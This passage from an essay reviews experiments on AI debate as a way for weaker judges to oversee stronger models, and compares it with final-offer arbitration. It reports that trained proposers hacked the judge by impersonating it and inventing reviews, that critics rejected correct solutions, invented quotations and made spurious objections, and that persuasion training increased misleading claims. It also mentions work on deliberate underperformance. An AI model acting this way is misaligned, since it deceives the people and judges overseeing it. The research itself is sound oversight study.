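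The researchers measured judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who always gives the same verdict. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of the solutions the judge approves that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that it approves. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the verdict "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", because it rejected none of the incorrect solutions. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.41.

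| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

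Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped when two conditions held. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge at this or less than one point better. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough.

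Second, the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can work through that case. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through a case like this. The three judges that gained from debate did so in 78% to 100% of those transcripts. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic but 16% to 31% with one, because it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead.

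The evidence for the second condition is weaker because both conditions failed in the same two pairings. A critic no better than the judge is little help, whether or not the judge checks its claims. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, as they also would have if they had copied its verdict. Checking should matter most when the critic is dishonest, but nobody told these critics to lie.

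Much of the gain came from reducing bias. Under consultancy, judges tended to approve whatever the proposer defended. In the three successful pairings, adding a critic lowered judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. Opus 4.5 had the opposite bias when it saw only the solution, rejecting many correct ones. Its approval rate for correct solutions rose by 33 points once it also saw the critic's opening verdict. The critic could correct both biases because it provided information about each solution, whereas a general instruction to be more sceptical would have pushed every verdict towards rejection.

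The size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. The researchers reran the judging of the Qwen3.5-122B coding debates with a stronger judge and with simpler instructions:

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3 |
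| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 2 |

The debate scores barely change when the judge's instructions are revised. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions in consultancy, where it heard only from the proposer. About half of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy therefore came from those instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7 points as the more reliable figure. The stronger judge gained little from debate because it could already find most of the errors alone.

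Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This fits the bridge example, where Bob needs to point to the wrong line only once. Rebuttals might help more against a critic who invents flaws, but these critics mostly erred by approving bad solutions. Rebuttals might also help in training, which the experiment didn't test. A second consultant who defended a separate solution didn't help the way a critic did. It made no detectable difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by nearly 6 points.

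The judge saw the same solutions with and without a critic, so these results can't show whether a proposer would have offered a better solution if it had expected criticism. Experiments with assigned positions have the same limitation.

### Do people gain more than AI judges?

Carro and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on questions of fact. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government funded research into such flights and gave up on them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds. They analysed the decisions of 507 people in five experiments, and balanced the groups so that about half of the people started with a false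 belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft has ever flown reliably.

The main result comes from the 92 people who each read one debate and then answered the question again. The comparison group is the 80 people who questioned a consultant.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
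| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Consultants, who defended the false statement about half the time, changed minds almost equally easily in both directions. They added noise and raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Debate corrected about a third of the people who had been wrong and misled about a tenth of those who had been right, so it must have conveyed some information about which statement was true. It also reduced a bias, since the group had started out worse than chance.

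The final accuracy of 57.6% is still low. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the result is consistent with guessing. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, also not significantly better than chance.

The AI judges started from a much higher level. The table shows some of those that received no instructions about what to believe. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

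| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

Most of the facts were probably already in these models' training data, so a debate gave them little new information while presenting a capable argument for the false statement. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model in the table, fell to chance accuracy, as though the arguments had overridden what it had learned. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and raised people's, but Claude was still right far more often, so the results don't imply that people should replace AI judges on questions like these.

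The researchers also assigned AI judges a true or false belief about the topic. Among judges assigned a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if it heard strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions, so the results are weak evidence about how debate affects a belief a model really holds.

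### Do panels of judges do better?

If judges' mistakes are mostly random, a majority vote should remove some of them. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested this after their experiments by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% for the same groups before the debate. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the best result for human judges.

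Most of that improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. Individuals in a largely overlapping sample were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right about 67% of the time. With only 72 groups, we can't tell whether the groups fell short of that by chance or because readers of the same debate shared errors.

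Group discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When a person discussed the question with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer abandoned it only 17.7% of the time. Neither voting among copies nor increasing a panel from three judges to seven produced a significant gain.

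Some of this failure is built into the experiment. In half of the AI panels, the researchers had given the majority a false belief, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share. Copies of one model may also share errors that nobody planted, which is the more serious concern. Mixed panels looked more promising. In seven-judge panels drawn from several companies' models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers also gave those judges different personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels.

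### Style and speaking order

A judge may also respond to things that have nothing to do with who is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues had AI models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories. The 369 human judges had not read the stories, and each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style:

- **Anchoring:** treating the facts in its own opening as the frame for everything that follows.
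- **Verbosity:** making the same case at greater length.
- **Jargon:** using legal or forensic terms that add no substance.
- **Fallacies:** relying on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when it used one of these styles and 49.7% when its opponent did. The average shift toward the manipulative side was half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate.

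If judges' leanings follow a bell curve, an 8.6-point shift corresponds to moving them by a little over a fifth of the judge noise. Ashenfelter and Dahl estimated that hiring an expert in New Jersey's police disputes had an effect of about two-thirds of the judge noise, so a manipulative style had roughly a third of the effect of a hired expert. As with experts, the effects might cancel out if both sides used it, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

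They also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model shifted toward the manipulative side and none shifted away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of wording that had already worked on an AI judge, and manipulative wording in general may have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also search for wording that works, so the screened debates may be more relevant to AI safety.

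In these results, manipulation also helped only the side that spoke second, which the average effect does not show. In debates without manipulation, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker was manipulative. Only 72 people read the debates without manipulation, so this difference may be due to chance.

The manipulative style hardly changed overall accuracy, which was about 52% with or without it, because the researchers gave it to the truthful side as often as to the other. Judges' bias toward the style would reduce accuracy if dishonest debaters used it more. Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate identified the manipulative side. They chose that side less often than other judges did, 48% of the time compared with 63%, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

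Speaking order may matter more than style. Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one speaking order, so this compares two pairs of stories. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories, so differences between them could explain some or all of the 22-point gap.

An AI judge showed the opposite tendency in experiments by Carro and colleagues (2025), which used the same model to judge every debate. When the speakers took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in all but one of the six pairings of models. That speaker can answer the argument the first has just made and has the last word. Because the questions were subjective and had no correct answers, the experiments show a bias but not how many errors it would cause.

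The same experiments seem to support somewhat the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, since models were more persuasive when they defended their own earlier opinions. However, the judge was another language model and may have shared those opinions. When it judged several debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing.

Research on AI judges outside debate suggests that such habits differ between models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when judges compared two responses in both orders, they picked whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. They also chose the longer response more often than people did. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several models favoured longer responses, one Claude model favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. A debater would therefore have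 to learn its own judge's habits.

Order bias is the easiest of these to control. If both debaters write at the same time, researchers can show the judge each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did. When debaters take turns, swapping their speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. In the studies by Michael, Khan and Carro and their colleagues, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, consultants defended their own solutions, and the models used could solve 61% to 74% of the problems unaided. It is easier for debate to outperform consultancy when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The judge's initial accuracy also matters. A judge who starts at 85% can gain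 at most 15 points, compared with 50 for a judge who starts at 50%, and has more room to fall.

Information that the judge can verify probably explains more. People were right 84% to 88% of the time when they could see genuine quotations from a hidden story, but only 52% to 63% when they had only the debaters' assertions. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is what Milgrom and Roberts's model would predict. A judge can also check a failing input for a program, but people whom the researchers had told not to look anything up could not check a claim about aviation policy in the 1970s.

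The studies also differ on how accurate confident judges were. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues (2026), people who rated their confidence at 85 or above after a debate were right 75% of the time. The most confident of the detective-story judges were right less than half the time. Some people in the first group may have half remembered a relevant fact, whereas nobody could have known anything about the fictional crimes beforehand.

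Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate, because a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them and a much weaker one can't follow the arguments. The best evidence that debate helps a capable judge less is the coding experiment in which the gain fell from 14 points to 3 when only the judge improved. The claim about much weaker judges is less certain. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B fit it, but human judges gained from debate even though the researchers consider them the furthest behind the debaters.

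The case of a very weak judge matters most for supervising systems far more capable than people. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. For a given skill gap, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but in all four games that chance fell as the system being overseen became stronger.

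## What do AI models learn when they are trained to win the judge's choice?

Training on a judge's verdicts teaches AI models both to give better answers and to fool the judge. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, adding a critic kept the answers accurate for longer, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. The critic did not become honest. When two proposals compete without a critic, training seems to favour whatever appeals to the judge.

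### Training models to defend assigned answers

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) provided the first clear evidence that debate training can help a judge, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read, and rewarded speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the debater's side. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Models trained as consultants, with no opponent, also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

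After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both with a different judge, GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultants had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge. Both judges are OpenAI models, however, so the debaters may have learned to exploit weaknesses that the two share.

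Rebuttals made little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The researchers assigned the answers, so training couldn't change which ones the models defended.

### Training against the judge alone

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems and let it choose its own answers. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

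In the simplest version, the model acted as a proposer with no opponent. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The proposer had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by the time it was 60% complete.

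In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the rest. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may type it after some of the others. The judge accepted the proposer's answer. The proposer had followed its solution with invented reviews, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob took no part in this version of the experiment.

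Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the judge is guessing:

(correct approved × wrong rejected − wrong approved × correct rejected) / √(approved × rejected × correct × wrong)

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The correlation between approval and correctness is 0.63. The proposer then learns to write more persuasively, and the judge approves all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation falls to 0.27. If each approval earns a reward of 1, the proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.97, even though its answers are no better.

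When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the models' skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than their skill at mathematics. The researchers suggest that the same trick for convincing the judge may work on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. This makes judge bias more dangerous than judge noise in training, because a bias rewards the same trick every time.

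### Adding a critic

The researchers then trained the same model to play a second role, a critic that reads the solution and argues against it. If the proposer's share of the votes is r, the critic receives 1 − r, so each gains only at the other's expense. Neither is rewarded for favoring a particular answer.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

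| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers shows roughly how well the model could have done with a perfect judge. The critic closed 45% of the gap between that level and the judge alone:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

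This percentage is much less certain than it looks because it is one small difference divided by another. A rough calculation from the paper's error margins gives a range of about 15% to 75%. Kenton and colleagues warn that their analysis understates the uncertainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained on the correct answers only once.

Comparing peaks makes the judge alone look too good, though, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably keep training while it fell. The lasting accuracy is therefore a more useful result than the extra two points. But training was slower, partly because only half of the training examples now taught the model to solve problems.

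The reward also overcame an instruction to give convincing but wrong answers. The proposer started with low accuracy, then learned to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak. The researchers call this a mild test. An AI that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

### What the critic learned

Rewards also overrode good instructions. In one version of the prompt, the critic was told that its "primary duty is to the truth" and that it should confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Critics prompted to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. The critic's reward of 1 − r was higher when a solution was rejected, whether or not the solution was wrong.

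Some of the criticism was useful. In one case the proposer found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could reach its lower limit. The critic pointed out that it couldn't, and the judge checked the algebra and agreed. At other times the critic complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. These complaints occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

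These results depended on word limits. In preliminary experiments without them, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a post about the paper, the team adds that accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects both correct and wrong solutions, the proposer gets no reward for either and has no reason to prefer the correct one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players.

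To solve this, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately for longer. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated.

The limits may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. If exposing a mistake takes 300 words, a proposer who makes it may not be penalised for it, so training could favour errors that are hard to explain briefly. Choosing a limit is easier when the developer has the correct answers. Without them, the developer would notice a critic who won every case but could easily miss one who won slightly too often.

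The team defends the critic's behaviour by comparing the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. On this view, the critic is allowed to lie as long as the proposer's answers improve, because developers discard the critiques after training. But the proposer and the critic are the same model, and half of its training rewards it for attacking solutions whether or not they are right. The team didn't measure whether this training makes the model less honest in other tasks.

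In a separate test, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic only when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. The critic's difficulty casts some doubt on Irving and colleagues' hope that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one.

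### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The proposer then learned to fool it sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more, bringing the proposer close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critic.

Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which stayed reliable without one. Rebuttals also had no measurable benefit in the untrained debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They may matter mainly when the judge can't check a critique without help.

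The arguments were worse than the answers. The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer replied with accusations in capital letters. But when the weak judge could read the rebuttal, it focused more on the mathematics, and the proposer's solutions improved.

### Why other experiments found something different

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

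These two results can occur together. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Many of those verdicts are mistaken, but training still favours correct solutions because they earn an average reward of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for wrong ones. As researchers at Arcadia Alignment point out, the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the verdicts remain informative on average. A critic that makes the judge too harsh on all solutions therefore does less damage than a proposer that finds a kind of wrong answer the judge tends to accept. Harshness does severe damage only when the judge rejects nearly everything, as happened at DeepMind without word limits.

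The Arcadia researchers, Gould and colleagues (2026), tested debate without training any model. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then calculated what would happen if each side made several attempts and kept the one that did best with the judge. If a proposer draws n of the 50 solutions at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that it keeps the one ranked k-th from the bottom is

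(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

With ten draws, the proposer keeps one of the judge's ten favourite solutions 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single draw.

Without a critic, this selection lowered accuracy on coding problems but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic prevented most of the loss on coding problems, but letting the critic choose its most damaging critique made essentially no further difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique usually added little.

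On some coding problems, the critic won by naming an input on which the program failed. One program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit both ends of a three-point line, starting from the middle. Its formula gave 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program and the stronger critique were both wrong. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other.

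| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics the model still had to learn | Easier mathematics that the model could mostly solve already | 28 coding problems, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tests |
| Private reasoning | Yes | Restricted to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) | None |
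| Pressure to win | Training | Training | Choosing among samples |
| Effect of the critic | Judge stays reliable for longer | Judge becomes less reliable | Helps, but optimising it adds little |

The easier task may explain why Wells and colleagues saw more hacking. If most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can win mainly by inventing some. Kenton and colleagues also think the easy problems led the team to restrict the models' reasoning, which made the experiment less realistic.

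Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a fixed critic is good enough, but in DeepMind's preliminary tests, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. This is probably because Arcadia chose among 50 solutions to one problem, while DeepMind trained the proposer. Training gives the proposer thousands of chances to find what a fixed critic misses, and it can produce a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, which choosing among solutions to a single problem can't do. Arcadia's method is also too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic, so its results don't rule one out.

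### Two proposals and no critic

The experiment closest to final-offer arbitration was a side test at DeepMind. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it thought was better, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. The model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would stop the judge from accepting a wrong one. The judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness, and direct comparison taught the model those preferences more efficiently. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that forcing a choice between two proposals doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

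In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a similar contest to study persuasion. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between the two messages in each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another AI then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

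| Model and task | Misleading messages before training | After training | Share of contests won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama, sales | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
| Llama, elections | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama, social media | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

The misleading claims increased in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

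El and Zou report the largest increase as 188.6%, which makes a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% sound more dramatic. Most messages were not misleading even after training, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won barely more often, so competition may not explain the whole change. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

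### Did the proposals move toward the truth or toward the judge?

In theory, parties who want only to be chosen should propose whatever the judge is likely to favour. In DeepMind's experiment, the reward measured how well the proposer convinced the judge, and accuracy measured how often its answers were correct. Both rose early in training, since solving the problem was a good way to convince the judge. Without a critic, the reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding a critic slowed this divergence by making wrong answers harder to defend, but accuracy still levelled off below what training on the correct answers could have achieved.

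None of these experiments measured whether rival proposals converged. In most of them, only one side proposed an answer. DeepMind's test had two solutions, but the researchers didn't report whether the solutions became more alike.

They didn't measure honesty directly either. Accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Even with a critic, DeepMind's proposer took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find sound reasoning harder to recognise on tasks with no objective answer, which are the tasks where developers most need a method like debate.

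Researchers have only begun to test more elaborate protocols in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to study how incentives can go wrong in prover-estimator debate. A model might also perform badly on purpose to avoid learning something. To investigate this, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to create models that persistently underperformed on some debate topics but not others.

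## Which changes to the procedure would favour honest proposals?

Changing the rules can remove the disadvantage of making an honest offer, but only if the judge is right on average. Most proposed changes to final-offer arbitration move offers toward the judge's expected view, so they do not correct the judge's bias. One of them makes the disadvantage of honesty much larger when the judge is biased. These changes also assume that the parties care about the size of the award. AI debaters rewarded only for winning already have an incentive to propose the judge's median view, and a new award formula would not change that incentive unless developers also changed the reward.

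### Imposing the judge's own figure

In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Brams and Merrill (1986) proposed combined arbitration, a mixture of the two standard procedures. If the judge's ideal award lies between the two offers, the judge picks the closer offer, as in final-offer arbitration. If it lies outside both, the judge imposes that ideal award. If the offers meet or cross, the final-offer rule applies.

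Suppose again that the land is worth 100 and that the judge is unbiased with a noise of 10. Under the ordinary rule, the city offers 87.5 and the owner asks for 112.5. If the owner asked for one more point, it would gain 0.5 points on average from the cases it wins and lose 0.5 by winning less often. Under the combined rule, the owner receives its own demand only when the judge's figure is between 100 and 112.5, which happens 39% of the time. When the judge's figure is above 112.5, the owner gets that figure whatever it asked for. By asking for one more point, the owner would now gain only 0.39 and still lose 0.5, so it should ask for less.

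With the standard model's symbols, the gain from one more point is F(b) − F(M) and the loss is ½ (b − a) × f(M). The gain is the area under the probability curve between the midpoint M and the demand b. The loss is the area of a rectangle of the same width, with height f(M). If the curve is highest at M, the gain is smaller than the loss, so both sides do better by moderating their offers until they meet at the median.

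Brams and Merrill prove this for a continuous, symmetric distribution with one peak. Without symmetry, one side may refuse to converge. In the earlier example where one arbitrator in ten favours figures around 200, the median is about 101. If both sides propose the median, it becomes the award. But if the owner asks for slightly more than the city offers, the arbitrator's own figure decides almost every case, and the average award rises to 110.

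When Dickinson's student pairs bargained under combined arbitration, a hybrid procedure, their offers stayed about as far apart as under the final-offer rule. Disputes were most common under combined arbitration, though not significantly more so than under final offers. Cautious bargainers should have settled more often under the combined rule, because it removes moderate awards and keeps extreme ones. Dickinson blames optimism, but inexperience may also have played a part, since each pair learned the rule just before using it and played only five rounds under it.

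### Making the loser's offer set the award

Deck and colleagues tested a different repair, amended arbitration, which Dao-Zhi Zeng proposed in *An amendment to final-offer arbitration* (2003). The side closer to the judge's ideal award still wins, but the loser's offer determines how much it wins:

award = 2 × (judge's ideal award) − (loser's offer)

Say the city offers 90, the owner asks for 120 and the judge favours 100. The city wins because its offer is closer to the judge's figure. The owner's demand was 20 above that figure, so the award is 20 below it, at 80, and the city pays less than it offered.

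The owner no longer gains by exaggerating, because the award depends on the city's offer when the owner wins and falls by a point for each extra point the owner asked for when it loses. The city doesn't gain from a very low offer either. If it offers 90, the owner can ask for 91, win most of the time and receive almost 110 on average. Both sides therefore propose the mean of the judge's ideal awards. If the offers meet or cross, the award is their average.

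Zeng's result holds even when judges split into two groups, where the ordinary rule may have no stable pair of offers. But because the parties aim at the mean of the judges' views, a rare large error shifts their offers in proportion to the size of the error. If one arbitrator in ten favours 200 and the others average 100, both sides would propose 110.

Both changes seem to favour honest proposals, but only when the judge is unbiased. The table shows how much more the city pays on average if it honestly offers 100 instead of making its best offer, assuming the owner makes the best possible reply.

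| Rule | Unbiased judge | Judge biased by 15 in the owner's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Final-offer | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Combined | 0 | 0.6 |
| Amended | 0 | 15 |

Under the amended rule, if the city honestly offers 100, the owner can nearly always win by asking for just over 100. The biased judge favours about 115, which is 15 points above the city's offer, so the rule sets the award another 15 points higher, at about 130. The city therefore pays about 30 points more than it offered, twice the judge's bias. The bias favours the owner, who would give up about 15 points by honestly asking for 100 under any of the three rules.

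The amended rule did well in the laboratory. Deck and colleagues ran 16 sessions in which students divided 100 experimental dollars. At first the students had to use arbitration. Later they could bargain for a minute, and each lost $15 if they failed to agree. They asked to keep about $51 on average under the amended rule, close to the predicted $50, and about $56 under the final-offer rule, where theory predicted $100. When they could bargain, they settled 93% of the time under the amended rule and 75% under the final-offer rule.

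The settlement rates are better evidence than the offers. The average offers under the two rules did not differ significantly, and the students may have chosen $50 because many people consider an equal split fair. *Amended final-offer arbitration over an uncertain value* (Deck, Farmer and Zeng, 2007) reports a later experiment in which the amended rule again outperformed final-offer arbitration but was "only weakly better" than conventional arbitration.

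The rule can also produce awards that few real parties would accept. In an example from the first experiment's instructions, two people are dividing $100, and one receives $155 while the other loses $55.

### What these rules ask of the judge

Armstrong writes each of these procedures as a weighted average of the judge's own figure, the closer offer and the farther offer. The final-offer rule gives the judge's figure no weight. Combined arbitration gives it full weight whenever it falls outside the offers, and amended arbitration gives it a weight of two. An error of one point in the judge's figure therefore moves the award under amended arbitration by two points, even if the same side still wins.

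A weak AI judge may have no figure worth using. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judges answered expert-level questions on which two stronger AIs disagreed. Working alone, the judges were right about 20% of the time. For every question, one of the two AIs had the correct answer, so a judge that imposed a third answer would always have been wrong. The amended formula also can't be applied to many questions, because it involves doubling and subtracting, which can't be done with answers such as "Alaska" and "Bali".

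Armstrong also describes a type of rule that only requires the judge to say which offer is closer. In one version, the award goes past the winner's offer by the whole gap between the offers. In the land dispute, the city would then offer about 95.8 and the owner would ask for about 104.2. These offers are a third as far apart as usual, but the award would still be either 87.5 or 112.5, as under the ordinary rule, so it would be no more accurate.

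### Adding a neutral proposal

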